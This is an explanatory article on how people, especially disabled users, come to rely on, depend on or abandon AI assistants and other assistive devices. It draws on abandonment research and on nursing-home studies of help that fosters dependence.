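# Reliance, abandonment and deskilling when people depend on AI assistants for daily functioning

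## What it means to depend on an AI assistant day to day

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that answers spoken or typed requests and often interprets photographs or live video. Some people use one for much of their daily functioning, meaning ordinary tasks such as cooking, travelling, reading post and keeping appointments. Many of them are disabled, and for them the assistant is assistive technology, meaning any product, from a cane to an app, that a disabled person uses to keep or improve what they can do. Rehabilitation teachers and care workers have argued for decades about how years of help affect the person who receives it. Chatbots came into wide use only after late 2022, so the evidence about them is thinner, and much of it consists of surveys, interviews and users' own accounts.

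Anne is an invented blind woman who lives alone, but real users have reported doing everything she does here. At breakfast she asks a smart speaker for the weather. She points her phone at two shirts to learn which is blue, and at a medicine bottle to confirm the dose. An app reads her a letter. On the way to the doctor she asks it where the station entrance is, and later whether she has found the right office. Back home, she photographs a stack of boxes to find the one from the pet shop, asks whether the cheese has gone mouldy, and starts to cook. The oven has a plain dial, so she opens a live video session, puts a finger on the knob and asks where 200°C is. The assistant describes the position as if the dial were a clock face. She turns the knob, asks again and adjusts it slightly.

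A blind former sailor explains his oven method in Blind Veterans UK's *How AI helps Richard live independently*. Most of the other tasks come from *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 20 blind and low-vision people a photo-describing app for two weeks in late 2024 and collected 551 diary entries, about two thirds of them from homes. They told participants not to make critical decisions based on the AI's answers alone, but participants still asked it about medicine doses and allergens. When one participant asked about the cheese, the app reported no blue mould, but a friend standing nearby saw some.

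### Reliance, dependence and what can go wrong

*Reliance* means using an aid for a task in the expectation that it will work. *Dependence* is reliance so strong that losing the aid would leave the task undone or done much worse. Imagining Anne's day without her phone shows the difference. If she has stuck a raised dot on the oven dial at 200, she can still cook dinner, but her letter stays unread until a sighted person comes by. She therefore relies on the app for cooking and depends on it for post. Calling someone "dependent on AI" means little without naming the task.

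Dependence is not a fault in itself. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on socially assistive technology, gives the example of a power wheelchair, whose user gets around "independently" with the help of paved roads, electricity and repair services. Anne used to depend on a neighbour to see things for her. With her app, she depends on a battery, a data connection and a company's servers instead. Whether she is better off depends on the neighbour as well as the company.

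*Overreliance* means relying on an aid more than its accuracy or availability warrants. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat it as a behaviour, such as accepting a wrong answer, and distinguish it from the feeling of trust. They also distinguish it from overdependence, a longer pattern of letting the machine replace one's own judgement, and point out that either can occur without the other.

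A person can overrely on a tool without depending on it. In *Striking the Technology Balance*, Altman (2025), who has taught cane travel for 36 years, describes a student who paced a street for more than half an hour looking for a bus shelter because her phone's GPS kept turning her round. Several times she came within twenty feet of it. Once she ignored the phone and walked further west, she found the shelter in a few minutes. Anne, with her letter, may instead depend on the app completely and still doubt it. Doubt is a bigger problem for her than for a sighted user, though. Chris, a blind man in Digital Accessibility Centre's *AI, Accessibility, and Trust* (2026), observes that blind people often cannot check a visual answer by looking, as sighted people can. This matters because the answers can be unreliable. In the diary study, 22% of follow-up questions drew a partly or wholly wrong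 answer.

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill a person once had, because an aid now does the task. Researchers usually measure it by how well the person does the task without the aid. For example, someone who plans every route by app for five years might find that she can no longer work out an address from the street numbering. Much of what people report about AI is based on impressions rather than measurement. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see AI dependence, one participant had noticed their coding skills starting to atrophy as they spent less time writing code and more time reviewing it. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduce a post by an autistic user who said they could no longer send an email without running it through ChatGPT first. Neither account includes a test without the AI, so it is unclear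 whether these people lost skill or only confidence, which can feel the same.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that losing skills to language models is more serious than losing them to calculators. In their comparison, a calculator user who gets slower at mental arithmetic has lost a narrow skill to a very reliable tool, whereas language models affect reasoning, writing and judgement all at once and are not reliably right. The reliability argument weakens as models improve, but the breadth argument weakens less, because a person needs judgement to notice when the model is wrong.

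An arrangement like Anne's can end from either side, and *abandonment* is the user's decision to stop. One disabled person asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of ointment, got instructions to chew four tablets twice a day, and stopped using AI for such labels. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports this case from a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, a US charity. Abandonment need not follow a failure. One of the autistic people in Ma and colleagues' collection accepted that ChatGPT could make life easier but quit because of its social and environmental harms.

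*Withdrawal* is the provider's decision to end, replace or materially change an aid that people use, as when OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT. An update can also count as withdrawal. Another respondent in the same survey described a screen reader and voice assistant that worked differently after an update, which was very stressful and involved an emergency.

In either case, Anne needs a *fallback*, another way to get the task done, such as a person, a simpler tool or an offline mode. For walking, the obvious fallback is the white cane, which works without batteries, software updates or a data connection, as Bartram notes in *The White Cane*. But a cane helps only someone who can still use it. APH ConnectCenter's *Become Your Own Orientation and Mobility Instructor* describes how its writer, who has worked with guide dogs for almost fifty years, practises with the cane while the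 dog is at the groomer.

### Help that replaces an ability and help that builds one

"Use it or lose it" is good advice about cane travel but not about sight, which Anne cannot practise. Rehabilitation specialists have established terms for this distinction. Van Patten and Keatley (2025), in *Cognitive rehabilitation for functional neurological disorder*, describe two approaches to problems with memory, attention and planning. Restorative training works on the weak ability itself, for instance through computerised memory exercises. Compensatory techniques accept that the impairment may persist and use alarms, calendars and notebooks to reach the same goal. *Compensation* is help that replaces an ability the person lacks. *Memory rehabilitation*, a review of such treatments, states that compensatory aids should improve daily life but are not expected to improve memory itself. An unchanged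 score on a memory test is therefore not evidence that a calendar has failed to help.

Van Patten and Keatley compare compensation to crutches after a leg injury. The comparison is a little misleading, because most people with a leg injury eventually stop using crutches. *Fading*, which means reducing help step by step as the person becomes able to do more alone, makes sense for them. But however well Anne does, the app should always read her the whole letter.

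Many tasks involve both kinds of help. Altman mentions Oko, an app that tells a blind pedestrian when the walk sign is on. The pedestrian can practise almost everything about the crossing except seeing the sign, including lining up with the kerb and judging traffic by ear, but a person who waits for the app and steps out may neglect these skills. Altman's rule is that students should first become proficient in the non-digital skill: braille before a digital recorder, route planning before a map app, and street crossing before Oko. Otherwise, he thinks, they will prefer the digital tool because it is easier, without understanding its limits.

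That is an experienced teacher's judgement, and he cites no trial to support it. It is also hardest on someone who has just lost their sight and has to read a medicine label tonight. Altman accepts part of this, since some blind people now need an iPhone to unlock their own front door, and he treats the question as when and how to introduce the technology.

The difficult cases involve abilities that a person could train with effort. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research on AI's psychological effects, cites Pierrès and colleagues' case of a dyslexic student who wondered how much people still need to learn spelling when software corrects it. Many of the autistic people in Ma and colleagues' study have trouble starting and ordering tasks, so they list everything they have to do in ChatGPT and ask it to set priorities. Ma and colleagues warn that this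 temporary help can become a permanent substitute for the ability, and that the user may no longer be able to start anything alone.

The warning applies only if the person would otherwise have been practising. Someone who used to sit for hours unable to begin was getting little practice anyway, and a permanent prosthetic may be right for them. This could differ between two people with the same diagnosis. Finding out would require measuring their unassisted performance over time, and social media posts cannot provide those measurements.

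### Who depends on AI, and for what

The American Foundation for the Blind's survey gives the broadest comparison of disabled and nondisabled users. Between 1 July and 15 October 2025, Silverman and colleagues surveyed 1,070 US adults with a disability or health condition and 665 without, online, by phone or in American Sign Language. They counted Siri, Alexa and automatic captions as AI, along with chatbots. Among disabled participants, 44% had used AI for visual descriptions, compared with 26% of those without a disability or health condition. Disabled participants were slightly more likely to have used it for captions (43% to 39%) and less likely to have used it for notetaking and writing (58% to 64%).

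Voice assistants were about equally common in both groups. The difference lay in how many kinds of task people gave them, and it was widest between blind or low-vision users and sighted ones:

| Task given to a voice assistant | Blind and low-vision users | Sighted users |
|---|---|---|
| Quick web search | 87% | 74% |
| Dictating messages | 82% | 54% |
| Starting or stopping routines | 81% | 59% |
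| Audiobooks or music | 74% | 44% |
| News or weather | 69% | 43% |
| Games | 25% | 8% |

Across the whole sample, 92% had taught themselves by playing with the tools. Only 9% had taken an online course, although 37% would have liked to learn that way. Cane users like Altman's students have an instructor who sets up mistakes and discusses them afterwards, but few AI users have had anything similar.

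A major limitation of these figures is that Silverman and colleagues sampled only people who already used AI. The percentages therefore don't show how many disabled people use it, and they leave out those who tried it and gave up before the survey. The sample was also well educated (about 72% had at least a bachelor's degree), mostly employed, and included just nine people with an intellectual disability. The figures also don't distinguish dependence from other use, since a blind user who dictates messages may depend on dictation or may just find it quicker than typing.

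Smaller studies include some of the people the survey barely reached. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) covers 45 people with cognitive impairment, 11 of them severely affected, who used conversational systems for health management and companionship. Doctors and relatives answered for 14 of them, so some of what is known about the heaviest users is second-hand. Fifteen participants used conversational tools for cognitive training, often on a clinician's recommendation. Many used more than one type of system, so the same person may use one program as a memory aid and another to improve their memory.

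AI assistants often save physically disabled users time or effort. Siân, who has limited dexterity, told the Digital Accessibility Centre that making a simple table in Word takes her around 45 minutes using the menus, but with ChatGPT she needs only one spoken instruction. *Reflections and Recommendations on AI Adoption Practice from a Mixed-Ability Research Group* (2026) describes a researcher with chronic pain who uses the AI features in a calendar and email program to rearrange events when an episode strikes, so their dependence comes and goes with the pain. According to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), people who speak through a communication device report that language models can both help and hinder them.

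People without disabilities can also become dependent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real chatbot conversations, describes a group of users who compulsively consulted the AI about routine decisions in every part of life and became distressed over message limits and lost conversations.

### Four questions about any aid

Anything a person comes to depend on, whether a care routine, an implant or a chatbot, raises the same four questions.

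How much reliance an assistant should encourage depends on the person using it. Ždanovič and Kubeková (2024), in a report for European disability services, describe people who control lights and heating by voice, need their caregivers less and feel more at home as a result. They also warn of over-reliance and advise services to foster skills that don't involve technology. It would be insulting for an assistant to urge Anne to try writing the letter herself, but an assistant that rewrote every email for an anxious, capable writer could do harm while seeming only helpful.

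Altman leaves the order of learning to the instructor's judgement. An adult using a phone at home has no instructor, so either the user decides which skills to keep up, or whoever designed the app decides by default.

The aid should fail *gracefully*, in a way that the user notices, understands and can work around. Anne would recognise an instruction to chew ointment as a mistake, but if the aid read out a 200 mg dose as 100 mg, she would have no reason to use her fallback.

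When an AI service changes or ends, the provider owes its users continuity, meaning the ability to carry on. A cane still works after its maker goes out of business, but when a company switches off a model that runs on its own servers, everyone who used it loses it on the same day, including people with no other way to read their post.

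## Why people stop using assistive devices

Insurers often regard an abandoned device as a bad investment and may refuse to fund another, as Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo note in *From abandonment to adoption* (2026). Someone who gives up a wheelchair because it never fitted can therefore lose the chance to get a suitable one. Researchers have been counting abandoned devices since the 1980s and still routinely cite a study more than thirty years old.

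In *Predictors of assistive technology abandonment*, Phillips and Zhao (1993) surveyed 227 adults with various disabilities about how they had chosen, obtained and used their devices. The respondents had completely abandoned 29.3% of their devices. They gave up mobility aids more often than other kinds, and abandonment rates were highest in the first year and after five years. Respondents were more likely to abandon a device if nobody had considered their opinion when choosing it, if it had been easy to get, if it performed poorly, or if their needs or priorities had changed.

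### Why each of the four would lead to abandonment

A therapist who measures someone for a wheelchair won't know about the step at the back door, or how her client feels about using the chair in public, unless she asks. In *Employment-Related Assistive Technology Needs in Autistic Adults*, Zhou, Richard and colleagues (2025) surveyed 501 autistic people in the United States. One respondent would have used aids more if the aids hadn't risked revealing the person's autism to their boss, an objection that no test of the device itself would uncover.

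Easy procurement is correlated with abandonment in survey data, possibly because someone who gets a device in an afternoon has usually skipped the steps that expose a bad match, such as a trial at home. Someone who spends four months arguing with an insurer also has four months to work out whether she wants the device. Selection may play a part too, because people with a mild need won't put up with a long application and can most easily do without the device. The survey correlation isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

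People stop using devices that perform poorly, and poor performance includes more than breakdowns. A hearing aid can work as its maker intended and still be too fiddly for an older person to handle. *Results of hearing aids use dispensed by a publicly-funded health service* reports on people a year after their fitting. Of the 47 who wore only one hearing aid or none, 12 found the sound uncomfortable, seven had trouble handling the aid and five had a faulty one.

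Petrie, Carmien and Lewis (2018) report in *Assistive Technology Abandonment* that, of the four factors, changed needs had the strongest association with abandonment. They point out that needs can change permanently, as when macular degeneration slowly destroys someone's central vision. They can also change temporarily. A Parkinson's tremor may get worse until a doctor adjusts the medication, and a dyslexic person may spell worse when tired. A device that is hard to adjust suits the user in only one of these states.

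This would also explain when people stop using a device. A bad match usually shows within months, while a good one can take years to fail, as the person's body changes or the device wears out. Phillips and Zhao's findings call for some caution because their respondents answered from memory, and people who have given up a device may remember how it was chosen less favorably than people who are still happy with theirs.

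### Why later rates differ so much

Later studies report abandonment rates from about 1% to 78%, and much of the spread comes from how the researchers counted. *Abandonment of assistive products* (2018), a study at a rehabilitation centre in São Paulo, found that patients had given up 19.4% of their products. It also found that 83.5% of patients still used at least one, so about one in six had given up all of their products. A researcher could report either the 19.4% or the one in six as the centre's abandonment rate, depending on whether they counted products or patients.

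Riemer-Reiss and Wacker (1999), in *Assistive Technology Use and Abandonment among College Students with Disabilities*, interviewed 53 American students who had experience with 134 devices and had abandoned 51. The 134 seem to leave out the abandoned devices, because the students reported six abandoned wheelchairs and only four in use. If so, the share abandoned is about 28% (51 of 185) rather than 38% (51 of 134). Both figures also call for caution because only 20% of the students whom the researchers tried to reach took part.

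Some people abandon their devices within months. Barak Ventura and colleagues cite a 2018 study of a low-vision clinic whose patients had abandoned 17% of their magnifiers, filters and similar aids at three months. In an Italian survey of 749 people, cited in *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke* (Ro, An and colleagues, 2026), 17.9% had given up their device within seven months. Phillips and Zhao found that abandonment peaked twice, once during the first year, and neither follow-up covered that full year. Of the Italians who gave up their device, 40% had never used it. Better repairs would not have helped them, because the problem was in how the device was chosen or provided.

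Some clinics do far better than this. In *Low Vision Rehabilitation in Older Adults*, a study from Ankara, 91.4% of patients still used their low-vision aid after a year, and those who had stopped needed a different aid because their sight had declined further. The researchers credit training before use and frequent follow-up. In *Compliance With the Use of Low-Vision Aids in a Greek Population*, 74 of 75 patients still used their aid, though 11 of the 74 used it rarely. Neither clinic compared trained patients with untrained ones, and the devices may explain part of the success. A review, *Global Patterns of Visual Disability and Low Vision Aid Prescription*, found that people kept using simple optical aids the longest, even though they read better with electronic ones, which cost more, were awkward to carry and were unfamiliar to some patients. So a high rate of continued use doesn't prove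 that a device is the most useful one available.

Customised devices for children are at the other end of the range. Omnicuris, a medical education site, summarises a 2026 study by Swisa and colleagues in which 37% of users abandoned devices made or adapted for them, so abandonment is not limited to mass-produced equipment. But the study included only 27 children and young adults, and one more or one fewer user abandoning a device would change the rate by nearly four percentage points. Children's bodies and abilities also change quickly, so a device tailored to a child may not fit a year later.

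The kind of device does not by itself predict abandonment well. Phillips and Zhao's respondents abandoned mobility aids more than any other kind of device, but in São Paulo wheelchairs had some of the lowest abandonment rates, while walkers, crutches and artificial limbs had higher ones. How much a person depends on the device may explain more. Someone who cannot walk has little choice but to use a wheelchair, while someone on crutches may recover or manage by holding on to furniture. The pattern is similar for hearing aids. *Factors Impacting the Use or Rejection of Hearing Aids* (Marcos-Alonso, Almeida-Ayerve and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies of 12,696 people and found that those with greater hearing loss, and those who needed the aid in daily life, were more likely to keep wearing it. A lack of perceived benefit was among the most common reasons for stopping.

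### The 78% figure for hearing aids

Articles on abandonment often repeat the claim that people give up as many as 78% of hearing aids. Petrie and colleagues cite a 1990s conference paper by Martin and McCormack and a 1990s book by Scherer for this figure, but they don't describe the sample or define abandonment. Barak Ventura and colleagues describe 78% as a current rate, but they cite a 2005 edition of Scherer's book.

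Studies that counted hearing aid users found much lower rates. In the publicly funded service, 26 of 200 people, or 13%, wore no hearing aid after a year. The real figure could well be higher, because the researchers lost 47% of the 376 people they had selected, and people who have stopped wearing their hearing aids may be less willing to come in for an appointment. *A health policy for hearing impairment in older Australians* cites an American study of 1,629 people in which 29% of those who had a hearing aid no longer used it.

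In the same American study, only 20% of the people with hearing loss had ever used a hearing aid. Counting everyone with hearing loss who doesn't use a hearing aid would therefore give a non-use rate of about 80% or higher, but most of these people never had a device to abandon. The 78% figure may have come from a count like this, though this is a guess. Without a sample or a definition behind it, the figure is not worth repeating as an abandonment rate.

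It also isn't always clear who has stopped. *Using attribution theory to explore the reasons adults with hearing loss do not use their hearing aids* reports on 20 adults who described themselves as non-users. When asked how often they wore their hearing aids, some answered "sometimes during waking hours".

### When stopping is a good sign

People sometimes stop using a device because they have recovered, but all these rates count them as having abandoned it. *Tracking mobility-related assistive technology in an outcomes study* (2008) followed 139 people who had left hospital with a recommended cane, walker, crutches or wheelchair. The researchers interviewed them about five weeks after discharge and again some 23 weeks later. By the second interview, only 23.3% still had the original device as their main aid. Counting everyone else as a failure would give an abandonment rate of 77%, even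 though rehabilitation aims to move people from a walker to a cane, or from a cane to no device.

Ro and colleagues distinguish *discontinuation*, when a person no longer needs the device, from *abandonment*, when the device doesn't suit the person or their surroundings. They interviewed ten people in South Korea who had been living with the effects of a stroke for an average of about 14 years, along with any caregivers who were present. All five who had used a walker had stopped, and the only recorded reason was that their walking had improved. All three who had worn a brace to keep the shoulder in its socket had also stopped, because the weight of the arm gave them neck and shoulder pain. A survey that recorded only whether people still used their device would not distinguish these two groups.

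Even after two long interviews with each person, the reasons for stopping were hard to separate. Nine of the ten had used a standing frame in hospital, and none kept using one at home. Some had recovered enough not to need it, but the frames were also expensive and too bulky for a home, and one person still needed a frame and couldn't get one. Eight of the ten had put away a manual wheelchair. One recorded reason was to practise walking, which is a form of fading that the user paces without a therapist.

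People also drop a device because something better has come along, and Petrie and colleagues count this as a "good" type of abandonment too. Their example is the talking colour detector, which blind people used for choosing clothes until phone apps could do the same job. Anne, who checks her shirts with her phone, may well have had one. The swap saves her money and gives her one less thing to carry, but it has a drawback that an abandonment survey wouldn't record. If her phone breaks, she loses its help with reading her post and getting to the doctor as well as with colours. If she has thrown the old detector away, she also has one less device to fall back on.

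Zhou and colleagues surveyed 501 autistic adults, 87% of whom had never received professional help with getting or using assistive technology. Their aids ranged from noise-cancelling headphones and reminder apps to Alexa and, in at least one case, ChatGPT. When asked why they had stopped using an aid, 99 people gave a usable answer, and the answers fell into two groups.

In the larger group, 57 people found the aid unhelpful, distracting, uncomfortable or too complicated. Some of them had been content with it until the maker changed it. One gave up because "the updates made it less user-friendly for my needs". Zhou and colleagues don't report how many complaints were about updates. This problem, where the product changes but the user's needs don't, hardly arises with a cane.

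The other 42 had outgrown the aid or wanted to manage without it. One had used a tool to practise eye contact and ordinary social behaviour, and stopped after learning all they felt they could from it. Another decided to type by hand to strengthen their hand muscles, although they were slow at it. Nobody measured how well any of these people did without the aid, so some may have gained a skill while others accepted slower or harder work for the sake of independence. They are entitled to make that choice, and a service that treats every departure as a failure and tries to win the user back would be working against them.

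### Matching the device to the person

One way to reduce abandonment is to match people and devices more carefully. The rehabilitation psychologist Marcia Scherer developed the best-known method for this, called Matching Person and Technology. It assumes that people stop using a device because it doesn't fit them, which can happen when someone chose it badly, nobody adapted it, or the user got too little training. A professional goes through a questionnaire with the user before they choose a device.

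*Predisposition to the Use/Non-Use of Mobility Aids in People with Neurological Impairment* (Jiménez Arberas, Pousada García and Ordoñez Fernández, 2026) describes the questionnaire's four parts. Nine items cover how satisfied people are with what they can do now, and 12 cover which parts of their life they most want to improve. Another 33 cover mood, motivation and relations with others, including whether the person often feels angry or sees their therapist as a friend. The last 12 are about a particular device, such as whether it fits the user's habits and whether they would feel self-conscious using it at work. The questionnaire took between 25 minutes and an hour to complete. It directly addresses two of Phillips and Zhao's predictors, since it collects the user's opinion and slows down the handover. It can help with changed needs only if someone repeats it, and Petrie and colleagues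 quote Scherer herself, writing with Galvin, on the "myth" that one assessment is enough.

The method is sensible, but the evidence that its questionnaire can predict who will stop using a device is weaker than its reputation suggests. Jiménez Arberas and colleagues report that earlier studies, including some of people with spinal cord injuries, linked users' expectations and sense of competence to continued use. Their own study covered 80 people in Spain with neurological conditions and mobility aids, of whom 14 had stopped or interrupted their use. The answers of those 14 did not differ significantly from everyone else's on any item. A separate correlation analysis linked stopping to three items: wanting to go to school or work, often feeling frustrated, and often feeling angry. But the questionnaire has more than 60 items, so about three would pass the usual significance threshold by chance.

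The researchers still see potential in the questionnaire, partly because the answers of the people who had stopped using their devices correlated strongly with one another. For example, those who felt safe using the device also tended to find it beneficial. But correlations within this group don't show how it differed from the people who carried on. Only 14 people had stopped, so the study could also have missed a real difference. A fair test of the method would compare people who went through the matching process with similar people who got their devices in the ordinary way, and count how many in each group were still using them a year later.

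### Whether any of this applies to AI assistants

Most people who use an AI assistant have never gone through a process like Scherer's. They download it, often for free, and teach themselves to use it, as nearly everyone in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey had done. This might suggest that many of them give these assistants up, and Barak Ventura and colleagues suspect something similar. They argue that fast releases and falling prices bring in more users but also expose them to more half-finished products, hardly any of which come with training.

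The paper rightly presents such claims about AI as hypotheses. Research on why blind people abandon apps is scarce, and the paper describes its evidence about apps in general as anecdotal. It also mentions Microsoft's closure of Soundscape, an audio navigation app, but a provider's decision to withdraw an app doesn't show whether users wanted to stop using it. One study it cites found that 87% of blind and low-vision people were interested in AI assistants, but this figure doesn't show how many were still using one a year later.

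One proposal is to follow users over time, through surveys or logs, and measure how many are still active after 30, 90 and 365 days, along with completed tasks, errors, training time and quality of life. The additional measures matter because measuring retention alone would repeat the old mistake of counting all stopping as failure. A person who used an assistant to learn to plan her week and no longer needs it would look the same in the logs as one who left in disgust. Someone who could manage alone but has stopped trying would count as a success at all three dates. Companies already have commercial reasons to keep people active, so researchers who treat continued use as success should also ask how each person does the task now.

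A year is also too short to catch Phillips and Zhao's later peak. Almost nobody has yet depended on a chatbot for five years.

Disregard for the user's opinion, one of the four predictors, applies to Anne with every update, even though she chose her app herself. The company can change the assistant's voice, layout or manner without asking her, much as happened to the autistic adults whose tools became harder to use. The predictor applies fully when an employer or a college picks the tool.

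In 1993, some assistive devices were easier to get than others, and this difference was associated with how long people kept them. Free AI assistants are all easy to get, so ease of procurement can't explain why people keep one and drop another. It does suggest that many people will try an assistant briefly and stop, usually without harm. Giving up a free app wastes no insurer's money, and the user can open it again tomorrow, whereas someone who has returned a wheelchair may wait months for another. Many people will probably use assistants on and off, like the hearing aid "non-users" who sometimes wore theirs.

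Changed needs may be a less common reason for abandoning AI assistants than for abandoning hardware. A leg brace can't adapt as the leg changes, but an assistant can give shorter answers as soon as a user who is tired or in pain asks for them. However, an assistant that works by voice is no use to someone who can no longer speak, and someone whose memory is failing may forget that the assistant exists or what to ask it. These users are the most likely to need someone to check on them, but those who taught themselves to use the assistant have no clinic to call them after three months.

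Poor performance ought to drive people away from an assistant, as it does from a wheelchair, but only if they notice it. A badly fitted brace hurts the wearer, whereas a misread letter sounds exactly like a correctly read one. Some people catch a mistake and stop using the assistant, as the person with the ointment did. Others may carry on for years with an assistant that is wrong more often than they think. If they were counted as users at 365 days, that would not show that the assistant works well for them. To find that out, a researcher would have to compare a sample of its answers with the actual letters and labels.

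## Nursing home studies of help that makes people less able

Abandonment figures count people who give up an aid, but people who keep accepting help may become less able to manage without it. In *Induced disability in nursing home patients* (1982), the physician Jerry Avorn and the psychologist Ellen Langer tested this with a jigsaw puzzle. They randomly assigned 72 nursing home residents, average age 78, to get help with the puzzle, to get only encouragement, or to be left alone. After four sessions, the residents who got help did the puzzle worse than they had at the start, and worse than the residents left alone. They also found it harder and felt less confident.

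Lack of practice could explain why the helped residents didn't improve, but not why they got worse. They may have taken the help as a sign that the puzzle was hard or that they seemed incapable of doing it. This is only one possible reading, but it would fit their loss of confidence.

On its own, this trial is weak evidence. Each group had only about 24 people and the P values were borderline, so a few residents having a bad day could have changed the result. Completing a jigsaw is not a skill people need to live at home, and four sessions are very little compared with years of care. The trial's strengths are that Avorn and Langer assigned the help at random and then measured unassisted performance. Most of the better-known research on care homes did neither.

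### What happened during morning care

For much of the 1980s, the psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues observed how care home residents and the people around them behaved. Lukas's German thesis *Abhängigkeitsunterstützungsskript*, titled after Baltes's term "dependency-support script", reviews five of their studies, three in Pennsylvania and two in Berlin. Observers watched each resident for three minutes at a time, in the morning, at midday and in the early evening. About every ten seconds, they noted what the resident did or how someone nearby responded. Washing without help counted as independent self-care. Asking for help, accepting it or refusing to wash alone counted as dependent self-care, so "dependent" describes a single act, not a person's overall need for help.

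An invented example using Baltes's categories shows how this could teach someone to be dependent. Ruth, who is 82, washes her own face while a care assistant makes the bed. The assistant says nothing, because adults don't normally praise each other for washing. Ruth then combs her hair, and the assistant leaves the room. An observer records two independent acts, neither of which got Ruth any attention.

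The next morning Ruth is tired and sits with the flannel in her lap. The assistant comes over, washes Ruth's face and asks about her daughter. The observer notes a dependent act and a response that supports it. On the third morning Ruth slowly starts to do up her buttons, and the assistant tells her to hold still and finishes them. The observer notes Ruth's compliance as another dependent act. Over the three mornings, Ruth has had company only when she was not doing things for herself.

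Psychologists would call the assistant's attention a reinforcer, a consequence that makes a person more likely to repeat what came before it. The assistant doesn't need to intend this effect. All the homes in Baltes's studies officially aimed to preserve or restore residents' independence.

Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980), in *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, recorded 1,428 acts by 36 residents and 17 staff over 23 days. Residents most often acted independently, but staff most often supported dependence. Staff were about three times as likely to support dependence as independence even when a resident had just done something alone.

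To work out what triggered a response, Baltes's team compared how often it occurred overall with how often it followed a particular act. Suppose staff supported dependence in 20% of all intervals but in 50% of those following a dependent act. The act would then predict the response, even if staff also helped often at other times. *On the social ecology of dependence and independence* (Baltes, Honn and colleagues, 1983) used this method with 40 residents, observed for 14 days on each of three occasions, three months apart. Residents reliably received support after dependent self-care. Independent self-care made no response more or less likely, and residents who chatted or read sometimes got encouragement.

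Summaries of this work often say that staff ignored independence, but the figures that Lukas collects are less uniform than that:

| Study | No response | Supported dependence | Supported independent self-care | Who was responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 1980 | about 50% | 30% | 11% | Staff |
| Pennsylvania, 1983 | 37% | 15% | 3.5% | About half staff, a third other residents |
| Berlin, 1986 | 59% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 5% staff, 85% other residents |

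The Berlin row is mostly about neighbours, who have little reason to comment on how someone washes. The Berlin staff encouraged independent self-care or other activity in about half of their responses and supported dependence in 22%.

The codes also don't show whether Ruth could have done up her own buttons. Some of the help observers recorded was surely necessary, since everyone in these studies needed some care. But the pattern was much the same for residents in better and worse health, and we would expect it to differ if staff were carefully fitting their help to each person's abilities.

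### Families and children's homes

Care homes run on fixed routines, so Baltes and her colleague Hans-Werner Wahl checked whether the same thing happened in private homes. They observed 22 older people in Germany during morning care by relatives or a visiting care service. The carers supported dependence about four times as often as independence. They were more likely than care home staff to encourage someone who did a task alone, but they still took over far more often. So the institution can't be the whole explanation. With only 22 people, the study can't show much about how relatives differ from professionals.

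A study of 20 children in two Berlin children's homes found, by contrast, that staff and other children responded in kind to whatever a child did, including independent self-care. Dependent self-care was less common than among older people, and it usually involved a child asking for something and getting it. Baltes suspected that many of these children couldn't do the task yet. She concluded that carers of older people assume incompetence because of age. That is plausible, but people also expect children to become more capable and old people to decline, and an observer's codes can't show whether carers are prejudiced or making a reasonable forecast.

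### Learned dependence and learned helplessness

*Learned helplessness*, a term from the psychologist Martin Seligman, describes someone who has come to expect that nothing they do will make any difference. Baltes argued that care home residents had instead learned that dependent behaviour gets results. Ruth, for example, gets company by sitting still. Baltes called this *learned dependency*, and Lukas describes it as a form of indirect control over other people. A helpless person would benefit from discovering that their actions work, but Ruth needs a way to get company without having to be washed.

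People use the terms loosely. *Designing technology to support greater participation of people living with dementia*, an interview study, applies "learned helplessness" to people who are afraid of making mistakes and rely more and more on a carer who tries to do everything for them. One man with dementia was terrified of going for a drink with his brothers and couldn't say why. Fear seems to cause the dependence in these cases, so giving people extra attention when they act independently might not reduce it.

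It is less certain than the name suggests that Baltes's residents learned to be dependent. If staff were teaching dependence, residents should have become more dependent the longer they stayed. But Baltes, Honn and colleagues found that behaviour was stable over the six months and that people who had lived there longer behaved much like newer arrivals. Most of the learning may have happened in the first weeks, before the observers arrived, or the frailest long-term residents may have died. Baltes argued that independence survived because finishing one self-care task, such as washing, is a small reward and a cue to start the next.

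*The distinctiveness of human aging II*, a paper on the social causes of ageing, cites this research as strong evidence that staff can create needs in people who didn't have them. There is strong evidence that staff helped in a way that could do this, but the observational studies didn't follow anyone as they lost the ability to manage alone.

In *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, an interview study from Hunan in China, care workers described residents who had received extensive help for so long that they lacked the confidence to resume tasks. The workers also mentioned pain, dizziness, weak muscles and fear of falling. One woman had always insisted on sitting in her wheelchair, but after she broke her leg she got used to staying in bed and refused the chair. It is hard to tell how much of her dependence was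 learned and how much came from the injury.

### When dependence is useful

Baltes thought people could sometimes be better off letting others do tasks they could do themselves. In *The Process of Successful Ageing* (1996), Baltes and Carstensen argue that people age well by choosing the goals that matter most to them, finding other ways to reach them when an ability fails, and putting their remaining effort into those goals. Their example is an old marathon runner who enters fewer and easier races, changes his shoes, warms up for longer and adjusts his diet. Letting someone else do the cooking can be part of the same strategy, because it saves energy for something else.

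They imagine a care home resident who asks for help walking to the music room. If she mainly wants to keep playing the piano, the help is sensible because it saves her strength for playing. If she mainly wants to keep her leg muscles strong, the same help works against that goal. An observer using Baltes's own method would record the same dependent act in both cases, and couldn't tell useful dependence from harmful dependence without knowing what the resident wants. Disabled people who employ personal assistants have made a related argument, that independence means control over how a task gets done.

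This qualification makes the theory more humane but harder to test. Almost any dependence could count as useful if the person has some other goal, and people adapt their goals to what they think they can do. A resident who has stopped walking because nobody encouraged her may sincerely say that she prefers to save her energy. Someone would have to ask her what she wants before the help becomes routine, and again later.

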